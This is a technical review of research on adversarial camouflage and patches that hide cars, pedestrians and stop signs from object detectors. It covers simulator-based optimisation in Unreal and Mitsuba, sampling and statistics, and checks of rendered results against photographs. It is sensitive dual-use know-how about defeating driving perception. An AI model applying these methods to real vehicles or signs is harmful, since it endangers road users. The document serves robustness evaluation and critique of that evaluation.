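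## 2025–2026: adversarial textures rendered inside the engine

The adversarial texture usually comes from outside the simulator, both in tests that score a detector and in tests that let an agent drive. As late as May 2026, Liu and colleagues in Harbin drew the camouflaged car in a separate renderer and used a mask to paste it into CARLA images, so the optimiser never worked with an image rendered entirely by the engine.

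A group at Georgia Tech and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates has built two systems that include the engine in the optimisation. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) joins Unreal Engine 5 to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that traces paths of light. *ALLUDE* (July 2026) uses Mitsuba 3, offers more objects, weather conditions and camera paths, and reports a much larger test.

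### How the two renderers share the work

Unreal can render a busy street in the rain but returns no gradient. Mitsuba returns gradients but has no walking people or weather system. UNDREAM uses both in one loop:

```
for each iteration:
    Unreal renders the scene with the current texture
    the detector processes the images
    the program calculates the loss and its gradient for every pixel
    Mitsuba turns the pixel gradients into gradients for the texture map
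    the optimiser changes the texture map
    Unreal loads the new texture
```

With L for the loss, T for the texture and I for the image, the calculation is roughly:

∂L/∂T ≈ ∂L/∂I_Unreal × ∂I_Mitsuba/∂T

The first factor comes from the full Unreal image, with its shadows and weather. The second comes from Mitsuba's simpler copy of the scene, so the result is only an approximation. Suppose fog blocks 80% of the light from a car door. Brightening the door's texture by ten points brightens the Unreal image by two, but a copy without fog predicts ten. This error does little harm if the optimiser is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses only the sign of the gradient g:

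T ← clip(T + α · sign(g))

PGD moves every colour value up or down by the same small step α, and clipping keeps the texture within a set distance of the original. Objects missing from Mitsuba are a bigger problem. If a lamp post stands in front of the car only in Unreal, the program treats the lamp post's pixels as part of the paint behind it.

The camera and the object must also be in exactly the same positions in Mitsuba as in Unreal. The user sets up the scene as a LevelSequence, Unreal's filmmaking timeline, which stores positions at certain moments and calculates those in between. A script reads the timeline and writes one Mitsuba scene file for each frame. Height is the third coordinate in Unreal and the second in Mitsuba, so the script swaps those two coordinates, and the point (3, 4, 1.5) becomes (3, 1.5, 4). Rotations are harder to convert. The conversion can fail when a camera points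 straight down, because two of its three rotation angles then turn it around the same axis, so overhead views are worth checking.

Units need checking too. Phute and colleagues list Unreal's unit as the metre, but the supplement to ALLUDE gives it as about one centimetre, which is the engine's default. Confusing the two could make the camera's distance wrong by a factor of 100. UNDREAM can render the object in plain white in Mitsuba, and comparing that image with the Unreal frame would reveal the mistake.

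Only the parts of the texture that the camera records receive a useful gradient. In UNDREAM's attack on a sphere, the side facing the camera changed and the rest stayed almost the same.

Phute and colleagues demonstrate the attack only on a small scale. In a park scene with one walking person, the detector DETR had an mAP of 100% before the attack. With no limit on how far the colours could change, PGD lowered it to 14.3% and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own steps, lowered it to 6.9%. When changes were limited to 78% of the colour range, PGD lowered it to 29.5% and Auto-PGD to 33.7%. The team also reports classification accuracies of 9.5%, 23.8% and 28.5%, which correspond to 2, 5 and 6 images out of 21, so the test set may have had only 21 images. The results include no random texture for comparison.

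### What ALLUDE changed

UNDREAM ran on Windows, but most research servers run Linux without a screen. On Linux, Unreal, Mitsuba and the machine-learning library PyTorch depend on conflicting versions of shared software and can freeze when they run in one program. *ALLUDE* avoids this by running Unreal in its own process. Unreal captures the scene and, for each iteration, starts a separate process that calculates the gradients, updates the texture and shuts down. Unreal then imports the new texture.

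The move to Linux also created a fault that could spoil a test without producing an error message. Windows automatically applies the brightness curve that image files normally use, but Unreal on a server without a screen saves the raw light values. A surface at 20% of full brightness is then stored as 0.20 instead of about 0.48, so the detector receives a much darker picture. ALLUDE fixes this by forcing the normal curve. Testers comparing results from two computers can check for this difference by first rendering the same ordinary car on both.

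The gradient calculation may have changed as well. UNDREAM calculates the loss on Unreal's images, but ALLUDE's supplement describes rendering the frames in Mitsuba and calculating the loss on those. The supplement doesn't explain how Unreal's rain or fog gets into Mitsuba's images, which matters for the weather results.

The team also separated CARLA's streets and objects from CARLA's own build of Unreal. They moved the Unreal 5.5 content into a 5.7 project, copying each asset with its dependencies and keeping the file paths, so that references between files still worked. They then deleted the blueprints that had broken and cleared the engine's cache, which forced Unreal to prepare the materials again. The resulting library has eight towns and 14,142 files and takes up 18 gigabytes.

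The library now lets a tester put a CARLA street into a current version of Unreal without installing CARLA. Because it doesn't depend on CARLA's software, it lacks the traffic and driving interface that a closed-loop test needs. The public release leaves out the scanned pedestrian for licensing reasons, so anyone repeating the pedestrian tests has to get that model separately.

### Choosing 100 tests from 5,400

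ALLUDE has settings for ten objects (each in its own scene), five camera paths, nine weather conditions, four optimisers and three detectors. That makes 5,400 combinations, and each needs its own optimised texture. The team ran 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling.

This method spreads a small number of tests evenly over every factor. For each factor, the tester writes a list with one entry per test, in which every value appears equally often, and shuffles each list separately. Reading across the lists gives the tests. Here is a made-up example that picks six of 18 combinations:

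| Test | Weather | Detector | Camera path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | A | Orbit |
| 2 | Fog | B | Static |
| 3 | Rain | A | Flyover |
| 4 | Fog | A | Orbit |
| 5 | Clear | B | Flyover |
| 6 | Rain | B | Static |

Each kind of weather and each camera path appears twice, and each detector three times, but both orbits use detector A and both static views use detector B. If the attack worked in tests 1 and 4 and failed in tests 2 and 6, the tester couldn't tell whether the path or the detector was responsible. More tests make it easier to isolate the effect of a single factor, but many more are needed to measure how two factors interact.

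McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced the method for slow computer simulations in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (1979, reprinted 2000). They tested it on a simulation of a burst water pipe, with four inputs and 16 runs. Over 50 repetitions, the estimates of average pressure varied about a quarter as much as with ordinary random sampling. They proved that the method has an advantage when the output always rises or always falls as an input increases. Weather conditions and detectors have no such order, so the proof doesn't apply to ALLUDE, but the sample is still balanced, with ten tests for each object, 20 for each camera path, and 11 or 12 for each weather condition.

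The team discarded 14 of the 100 tests because the detector didn't find the ordinary object at all. An attack counted as a success if it brought the mAP for the object's class below 0.5. This happened in 40 of the remaining 86 tests, or 46.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Counting the discarded tests as successes would have given 54%, and counting them as failures 40%. If the ordinary object already scored 0.4, the test stayed in the sample and could count as a success even if the attack changed nothing.

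### Objects and camera paths

| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 |

The team thinks detectors recognise pedestrians and fire hydrants mainly by their outline, which a texture can't change, and objects such as buses, traffic lights and stop signs more by their surface. But the stop sign was among the hardest objects to attack, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Other factors could also explain the results. The attack could change only the pedestrian's clothes and the face of the stop sign, but the whole surface of the other objects. The team also points out that Unreal applies the texture differently to different objects. Each object appears in only one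 scene, so the fire hydrant's result could be partly due to its street.

To compare the factors, the team fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the chance of success from the five factors. They measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ln(likelihood of the model) / ln(likelihood without any factors)

They then removed one factor at a time and recorded how far R² fell. Even a factor with no effect improves the fit a little by chance, and the improvement grows with the number of values it can take. The last column shows this expected gain in R², which is about (number of values − 1)/119 for 40 successes in 86 cases.

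| Factor | Fall in R² | p-value | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 | 8% |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 | 3% |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 | 7% |
| Optimiser | 2% | 0.51 | 3% |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 | 2% |

Of the five factors, only object and camera path have effects clearly larger than chance would produce. But the model estimates 26 coefficients from only 40 successes and 46 failures, so even these two effects need to be confirmed in a larger test. Each weather condition has fewer than ten cases on average, so the test could easily miss a difference between 30% success in one condition and 60% in another. The lack of a significant weather effect therefore doesn't show that attacks work equally well in all weather.

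For the camera paths, the team gives only percentages. If each path started with 20 tests, just one set of counts fits these percentages and the totals of 86 cases and 40 successes:

| Camera path | Successes | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, raised and pointing down | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45–94% |
| Tight orbit, 5 to 10 metres away | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Wide orbit, 20 to 30 metres away | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
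| Static, in front of the object | 7 of 17 | 41% | 22–64% |
| Flyover, 6 to 30 metres away | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |

The team concludes that static views are the easiest to attack, but the static frontal view had a lower success rate than either orbit. The raised view had the highest rate, but the team discarded 11 of its 20 tests because the detector missed the ordinary object. A static camera records nearly the same picture in all 48 frames, so the detector tends to find the object in every frame or in none. On an orbit or flyover, the detector only has to find the object once for the test to stay in the sample, so the rule for discarding tests affects static and moving cameras differently. The low rate for the flyover is the clearest sign that changing views make an attack harder.

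The success rates by detector were 56% for Faster R-CNN, 48% for DETR and 38% for YOLOv11, differences that chance could explain. Success rates by optimiser ranged from 41% to 57%. FGSM, the simplest optimiser, takes one large step per batch of frames and makes 4 updates in total, while AutoAttack makes 80. If careful optimisation caused most of the successes, AutoAttack should have a clear lead. It doesn't, possibly because almost any strange surface would have worked in many of these cases. The optimisers started from random noise, but the team didn't measure how often that noise succeeded on its own. With only about 21 cases per optimiser, the test could also have missed a real 20-percentage-point advantage for AutoAttack.

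### Three published camouflages and a random texture

In a separate test, the team put finished textures on an Audi E-Tron and measured DETR's mAP. They used the CAMOU pattern, which came from a clone network, and the FCA and RAUCA textures, which came from neural renderers. They also optimised their own texture against DETR.

A published texture may not fit another copy of the same car. CARLA's E-Tron mirrors one pattern on its left and right sides, whereas the published textures have a separate area for each side. The two meshes have the same 23,145 faces, so the team copied the texture coordinates over face by face and rendered a test pattern to check the result. Without this step, the camouflage would have been scrambled and would probably have seemed ineffective.

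Lower scores in this table mean a stronger attack. The weather tests use one static camera, and the camera-path tests all take place at clear noon.

| Condition | Ordinary | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
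| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static frontal camera | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
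| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The camera in the weather tests is described as frontal in the paper's text but as raised in its table. It must have been the raised one, because the frontal camera would have made the clear-noon row identical to the static frontal row. The rows differ: FCA, for example, scores 1.00 in one and 0.53 in the other. The team had optimised their own texture from that same raised position, at clear noon.

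They describe that texture as "weather-invariant" because it brought the score to 0.00 in all nine conditions. The random texture did almost as well in five of them. It cut the score from 1.00 to 0.10 at dusk, to 0.00 at night and in heavy fog, and to 0.10 or less in medium and heavy rain. Optimisation can therefore account for at most 0.10 of the drop in those conditions. At clear noon and in light or medium fog, the random texture had no effect and the optimised texture still hid the car, which is good evidence that the optimisation worked there. In light rain, optimisation accounts for about half of the drop.

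Comparison with the random texture also changes how effective the published attacks appear. CAMOU never beat the random texture by more than ten points, though it would seem to work well at dusk, at night and in most rain if ordinary paint were the only control. In heavy fog, the random texture hid the car while CAMOU did not. FCA had a clear advantage over the random texture only in light and medium fog. RAUCA, although optimised against YOLOv3 instead of DETR, outperformed the random texture in the same four conditions as the team's own camouflage.

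Over the four other camera paths, the mean score was 0.81 for the random texture, 0.71 for the team's texture and 0.46 for RAUCA. The team's texture averaged lower than the random one only because of the static frontal camera. The two were equal on the wide orbit, and the random texture lowered the score more on the flyover and the tight orbit. CAMOU and FCA also did no better than random noise, on average, when the camera moved. Only RAUCA beat it on all four paths, though by just 9 points on the flyover and 11 on the tight orbit.

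The way the textures were optimised may explain this. The team optimised their own texture from a single camera position, which leaves surfaces hidden from that camera almost unchanged. If the texture started as random noise, as in the 100-case experiment, a camera circling the car would record leftover noise from some directions. RAUCA used images from many positions around the car.

RAUCA and the team's own texture became much weaker when the camera moved. At clear noon, the random texture, CAMOU and FCA had no effect from the static raised camera and a slight effect on the moving paths. The team reports that every texture became much weaker in motion, but they seem to be comparing scores in motion with successes in bad weather, which changes both the camera movement and the weather.

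Earlier random controls had almost no effect on detection of the jeep in Unity, but against DETR in PADetBench they were nearly as strong as the best attack. The ALLUDE scores show that changing the light can produce such a difference even when the car, detector and camera position stay the same. Testers therefore need a random control in every condition, because they can't measure the effect of a random pattern at noon and subtract it from a result at night.

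Without a random texture for comparison, a low score at dusk or at night is weak evidence that the optimisation worked, even if the detector reliably finds the ordinary car. This applies to UNDREAM's demonstration, to the 40 successes in ALLUDE's own sample, and to earlier tests that also lacked one, such as DCI, where FCA had a much larger effect at night than at noon in one scene.

The scores in the table are less precise than they look. Each weather score comes from 48 frames of a parked car and a static camera, so the nine conditions provide little more information than nine pictures would. A small change in the camera's position could turn some of the zeros into ones. The test also covers only one car model, one detector and one random texture, and another random texture might have done better or worse at dusk. The results show that a random texture can hide a car from DETR in some conditions,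 but not how often this happens with other cars or detectors.

### Why studies disagree about weather

In the 100-case experiment, the weather made no detectable difference. In the test of published textures, FCA's score ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 depending on the weather. These results don't contradict each other because they answer different questions. If T_w is a texture optimised in weather w, and s(T, w) is the detector's score for texture T in weather w, the two experiments compare:

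optimised for each condition: s(T_noon, noon), s(T_rain, rain), s(T_fog, fog)

one fixed texture: s(T, noon), s(T, rain), s(T, fog)

The 100-case experiment is meant to compare the first set of scores, which show whether an attacker who knows the weather can make a texture for it. The second set shows what happens when the weather changes after a car has been painted. For a physical attack, the second set is usually the important one, because the camouflage can't change when it starts to rain.

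The 100-case experiment may not answer the first question. If Mitsuba's images contain no rain or fog, the textures were optimised in clear weather and then tested in bad weather. Those cases would show how well clear-weather textures carry over to rain and fog, and the label "optimised in fog" would be misleading.

Fixed textures can also differ in the range of weather used to make them. RAUCA trained its texture in 16 kinds of weather, which made the attack considerably stronger in its own tests. When ALLUDE tested RAUCA's texture, it worked in all nine conditions, but so did ALLUDE's own texture, which was optimised only at clear noon. ALLUDE's test therefore provides no evidence that training in varied weather helps, although a test with more camera positions might have.

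The measured effect of weather also depends on which conditions are tested. Nesti and colleagues found that weather had little effect, but they did not test night or fog. DCI's results were similar in different weather, but not in every scene. Bad weather can make both the adversarial pattern and the detector less effective, so the average change over many conditions may also be close to zero.

A better experiment would optimise one texture in each of ALLUDE's nine weather conditions and test every texture in all nine. Of the 81 resulting scores, nine would measure how well a texture works in the weather it was made for, and 72 how well it carries over to other weather. Testing ordinary paint and five random textures in each condition would add 54 tests, for a total of 135 per car and detector. An orbit at several places would make each score much more reliable than 48 copies of the same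 view.

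## 2023–2026: simulated results checked against physical captures

The weather scores for FCA, RAUCA and the other textures in ALLUDE's test all come from rendered images. To check whether they hold for a real car, a tester has to photograph one with the same texture under matching conditions and run the same detector on both sets of images. If a camouflage hides the car in 60% of the renders and 35% of the photographs, the sim-to-real gap is 25 percentage points. A pattern can also work better on the real object than in the simulator.

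### From the texture file to the detector

A colour in a texture map changes several times before it reaches the detector, and a simulator can get each change wrong.

A screen can show saturated greens and blues that ordinary inks can't reproduce, so the printer substitutes the nearest colours it has. Many attacks therefore include a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from a list of printable ones. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with their prints and identifies poor colour reproduction as a key reason patches fail in the physical world. But duller colours don't always weaken an attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of stickers on vehicles seen from almost directly above, measured which colours its inks could produce.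 When palettes had the same number of colours, stickers in fully saturated colours were no more effective than stickers in the measured ink colours.

The printed surface also reflects light like a weak mirror. A glossy coat reflects about 4% of the light when the camera faces it directly and about 25% when the camera is 75 degrees to the side. Suppose a pattern's dark cells scatter 5% of the light and its bright cells 80%, a ratio of 16 to 1. Under an evenly bright sky, the reflection at 75 degrees raises these to roughly 30% and 105%, and the ratio falls to 3.5 to 1. A simulator that treats the camouflage as matt paint won't reproduce this loss of contrast. The decal study lists the renderer's model of materials and light as one possible cause of a gap, but its data can't separate that cause from the printer or the test object.

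The lens and sensor then add blur and noise. In the 2025 end-to-end study, three camera models each took four photographs of an unchanging laboratory scene, 30 seconds apart. Most pixels changed from one photograph to the next. The study concludes that patches have to be optimised physically. This evidence is not enough to support that conclusion, because tiny changes in most pixels may not affect a detector. It would be more useful to know how often the detector's output changes between two such photographs.

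After that, the camera's software adjusts exposure and colour balance, sharpens the image and compresses it. Testers can rarely switch off all of this processing, so its effect is hard to measure separately.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attacks robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The attacks were weaker in physical tests than in simulation, which the paper attributes to greater clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion in the physical videos. It doesn't measure the effect of each difference separately.

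A detector may work less well on rendered images than on photographs. Li and colleagues had to fine-tune two YOLO detectors on CARLA images because the standard versions did poorly on them. Fine-tuning improves the simulated test, but the resulting detector is not the one that would process real photographs.

### The same hue change, made twice

In 2024, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh measured in *Breaking the Illusion* how much results can depend on whether the light is changed physically or digitally. They arranged six objects indoors, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket, and added a printed patch designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything in the scene. They changed the scene's hue with a coloured lamp, then made the same change digitally, using a small neural network to match the lamp's effect as closely as possible.

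The patch failed under the lamp, where the detector's mAP was 0.40, but worked in the digital version, where mAP was 0.14. When the team tried the full range of hues, the physical patch failed between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta. The digital patch was only slightly weaker between 150 and 200 degrees and worked at other hues.

One likely reason is that a colored lamp removes color contrast that a digital hue shift keeps. Suppose a blue lamp gives off only a tenth as much red and green light as blue. A red cell that reflects 90% of red light and 10% of the rest then sends the camera 9% red, 1% green and 10% blue. A matching green cell sends 1% red, 9% green and 10% blue. Both look almost black with a blue tint. Shifting the hue by 240 degrees in software turns the red cell blue and the green cell red, so the contrast between them stays as strong as before.

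Brightness had a similar effect. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and raised the room light from 4 to 61 lux. The digital patch worked at every brightness, but the physical one stopped working once the image clipped, meaning that bright areas exceeded the highest value the sensor can record. Areas at 110% and 150% of that value both come out white. A camera with automatic exposure would have compensated for some of the added light.

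Digital and physical results agreed much more closely for changes in geometry. In both the photographs and the digital images, the patch still worked when rotated up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but only up to about 20 degrees around the third. Larger patches were also more effective in both, although the effect was stronger in the digital images.

This study's digital images were edited photographs, not renders. A game engine multiplies the lamp's colour by the surface's colour, so it would reproduce much of the lost contrast. The hue result is therefore stronger evidence against overlays and simple colour adjustments than against CARLA. It also comes from one indoor scene and patches on ordinary paper.

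### Patches on photographs of real signs

*REAP* avoids some of these problems by adding only a patch to a real photograph. Its 14,651 signs come from 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, a program finds the outline and usually four reference points, then uses them to calculate how a flat patch would look at that angle. The researchers checked the results by hand.

To match the light, the program compares the real sign with a standard picture of the same sign and adjusts every value P in the patch:

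P_relit = αP + β

β is the brightness of the sign's dark parts, and α is the difference between its light and dark parts. On a shaded sign with dark parts at 0.1 and light parts at 0.5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. A patch cell of 0.9 then becomes 0.46, and a cell of 0.2 becomes 0.18.

To check this, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and digitally added the patch to the pictures without one. Only moving and scaling the patch gave an average corner error of 1.72, which the full perspective calculation reduced to 1.13. The remaining error in the patch's pixel values was 0.11, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

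The researchers then repeated a simpler test from earlier papers. They took one synthetic picture of each type of sign, added a patch, rotated the sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random onto street photographs. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on these synthetic signs, followed by the ASR on real ones. Both rates count only signs that the detector found when they had no patch.

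| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73 / 39% | 89 / 39% | 57 / 28% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88 / 56% | 91 / 53% | 73 / 38% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 100 / 82% | 100 / 86% | 96 / 84% |

The simple test exaggerated the attack's effect in every case, by 50 points for the small patch on YOLOF. It also ranked the types of sign incorrectly, since those easiest to attack in the simple test were often not the easiest on real signs. The incorrect ranking is the more serious problem, because a tester could correct for a constant exaggeration but could not recover the right ranking from the test's results.

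Part of the difference comes from lighting. Without the lighting adjustment, the ASR rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while leaving out the perspective adjustment had less effect. Another part may come from the signs. The team made separate patches for the two tests, and a patch for the simple test has to work on only one picture of each sign, whereas real signs are faded, dirty or partly hidden. The main results don't include a test with a plain square of the same size, so they don't show how much of the largest patches' effect came from just covering the sign.

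Unlike a simulator, *REAP* uses images with real streets, weather and camera effects, similar to those the detector was trained on. But a tester can't move the camera five metres closer, clear the fog or return to the same sign at dusk. The real size of each sign is also uncertain. Stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, but the benchmark assumes one standard size for each type of sign. A 10-inch patch should cover about two fifths of the width of a 24-inch sign and one fifth of a 48-inch sign.

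The 44 photographed pairs show that the digital patches look similar to printed ones, but not that a detector fails on the same pictures.

### Rebuilding a real place from photographs

*AdvScene* compares the failures directly and lets the tester move the camera. It rebuilds a real place from ordinary photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, the method that produced the car with hidden textures. The model consists of soft blobs called Gaussians, each with a centre, size, orientation, colour and opacity. The program works out where the camera was for each photograph, renders the blobs from that position and adjusts them until the render matches the photograph. It can then render the place from new camera positions.

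To calculate a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and blends their colours:

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour. A second blob with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, and the last 20% comes from whatever is behind it.

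Adding the patch is harder than rebuilding the place. Attackers often optimise a patch on a single photograph, which the researchers call the anchor view. Many 3D arrangements of blobs would reproduce that photograph, including one in which the patch floats in front of the sign and appears to drift off it when the camera moves. The program therefore recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds small new ones for fine detail, keeping the new blobs close to a plane fitted to that surface. It also renders the scene from other positions and penalises any change outside the patch.

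The result is a fixed patch in a scene where the camera can move. The team calls the set of conditions in which the patch works its operational envelope:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Each θ is one combination of camera position, camera direction and lens settings, and Θ is the full range under test. S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For example, a patch might work only from 1 to 3 metres away and within 40 degrees of head-on, limits that a single success rate would not show.

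For attacks that make a model miss or misclassify an object, the team also calculates the attack gain in a group of conditions B:

AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

If a detector misses a distant sign in 50% of views without a patch and in 70% with one, the attack gain is 20 points. Because the baseline is an unpatched sign, the gain includes any effect that an ordinary odd sticker would have. A tester could remove that effect by subtracting the miss rate with a random patch instead.

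### Errors that cancel in the average

To check the renders, the team used seven objects: three road signs and four office items, including a laptop and a book. For each object, they made a patch meant to change the label given by a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier. They printed the patches, attached them to the objects and took about 305 photographs of each object. The program estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from that position.

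They also made an overlay for every position by warping the flat patch to fit the view and pasting it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows the ASR for the photographs and for both kinds of simulated image.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | Embedded patch | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
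| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Overall, the embedded patch's simulated success rate differed from the real one by 0.7 points, which the team reports as 99.30% consistency (100% minus the difference). But beyond 3 metres and nearly head-on, the simulated rate was 42.17% and the real one 24.70%, an error of about 17 points. The researchers suspect that small mistakes in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills few pixels.

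This error barely shows in the average because errors in the opposite direction offset it. The renders overestimated the attack in five of the eight groups and underestimated it in three. Two of the groups have errors of +4.4 and −4.0 points, which would average only 0.2 if the groups were the same size. The long-range photographs also count for little in the total. They can make up at most about 30% of the set, given how small the overall error is. With more of them, the same renders would have seemed much less accurate.

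The overlay shows the same effect on a larger scale. It predicted that the attack would succeed in 59.85% of views close to the object and more than 45 degrees to the side, where the real patch succeeded in only 0.19%. A rate of 0.19% implies at least 500 photographs in this group, about a quarter of the total, so this error alone should raise the overlay's overall ASR by about 14 points. The overall figure was only 6.5 points too high because the overlay underestimated the attack in six of the other seven groups. The mean absolute error across the eight groups, weighted equally, was 19 points for the overlay and 6 for the embedded patch.

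Errors can also cancel within a group. If the real patch works only in pairs 1 to 50 and the rendered patch only in pairs 51 to 100, both have an ASR of 50% and the consistency is 100%, but the two patches disagree on every pair. Overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96% could result from agreement on anywhere from about 9% to 99% of pairs. The eight groups narrow this range, but since the team had matched pairs, the simplest check would have been to count how many agreed.

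The table also shows that, at more than 45 degrees, the real patch almost never worked from under 1 metre but worked in two thirds of photographs from 1 to 3 metres. Distance alone is unlikely to explain this. The groups may contain different objects, such as books in one and road signs in another, which could also affect the results. Separate results for each of the seven objects would settle this.

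### From seven objects to driving scenes

After this check, *AdvScene* measured envelopes in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. The team varied nine camera settings one at a time, using 91 values per setting and three noise variants per value, for 2,457 renders per scene.

Attacks meant to produce a particular label worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly away from it. Rolling the camera had little effect because the patch stays the same size and shape in the image. In the driving scenes, the range of camera positions where attacks worked was uneven, because a vehicle passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera in one direction makes the view more oblique. Larger patches were more effective than small ones but failed at the same distances and angles.

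Expectation over transformation was the only optimisation technique that greatly widened the range of conditions in which the patches worked. Patches optimised without it barely worked outside the anchor view. Varying angle, size and position during optimisation provided most of the benefit, while varying only blur and noise provided almost none.

The non-printability score had hardly any effect on the envelope, but this test couldn't have shown its main benefit. Nobody printed the patches used in the large-scale renders. The renders reproduce the patches' digital colours, so a colour that no printer can make works as well as any other.

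The physical photographs also support the driving results less directly than the number of scenes might imply. The matched photographs tested a classifier on seven objects, mostly from close up, whereas the driving scenes tested whether two detectors missed a sign. The team says it interprets the main trends at near and medium distances, where renders and photographs agreed best. But vehicle cameras usually record roadside signs from well over 3 metres away, where the renders had overestimated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 points.

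The method also cannot change the weather or sunlight, because it rebuilds a place under the lighting in the original photographs. The team lists shadows, print defects, surface reflection and motion blur among the factors the method omits.

### Scale-model cars

Wrapping a full-size car is expensive, so several groups print their camouflage for a scale model. In the CNCA study, Lyu and colleagues photographed 1:12 scale models of the Audi E-Tron 96 times each, from different heights, directions and distances. YOLOv3's AP fell from 0.705 on the ordinary model to 0.363 on the camouflaged one. In CARLA, it had fallen from 0.712 to 0.485, so the camouflage seemed more effective on the scale model than in the simulator.

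This probably reflects the conditions more than the camouflage. The CARLA images included fog and night scenes, and the photographs cover a different set of positions. The physical results also include no random pattern, which in CARLA accounted for nearly a third of CNCA's effect on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 is the only detector in both sets of results. In the RAUCA study, Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of model and took 432 photographs in different light. They report that RAUCA outperformed earlier camouflages in these photographs too.

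A scale model reproduces geometry well. A camera 83 centimetres from a 1:12 model has the same view as one 10 metres from the real car. But light from the model crosses only a twelfth as much air, so haze has less effect. The gloss of the print may also differ from that of a car wrap, and a camera at close range blurs more of the background. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, the share of a die-cast model that a sticker covers carries over to a full-size vehicle, but surface finish, the path through the air and the movement of the aircraft do not.

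The decal study's simulated success rate was 12.1%, and the upper limit for its physical rate was 13.3%. These results are compatible, but the study concludes only that its physical sample is too small to reveal a gap. Zero successes in 21 independent trials would also give an upper limit of 13.3%. The study's controls showed that much of the decal's apparent effect on detection came from having any object of that size on the vehicle.

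### Plain squares on a stop sign

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues included such controls from the start in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026). They used a Quanser QCar, a small test vehicle with a camera and an onboard computer. To adapt the detector to this camera, they trained it on traffic signs pasted onto backgrounds the vehicle had recorded, and reproduced the camera's lens distortion.

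An image generator made three patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The team compared them with plain white and black squares in three sizes, at three positions on the sign and from five distances. The vehicle and sign stood still for 15 seconds while the detector ran. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the ordinary stop sign and the mean change the largest patches caused.

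| Distance | Ordinary sign | Plain squares | Optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

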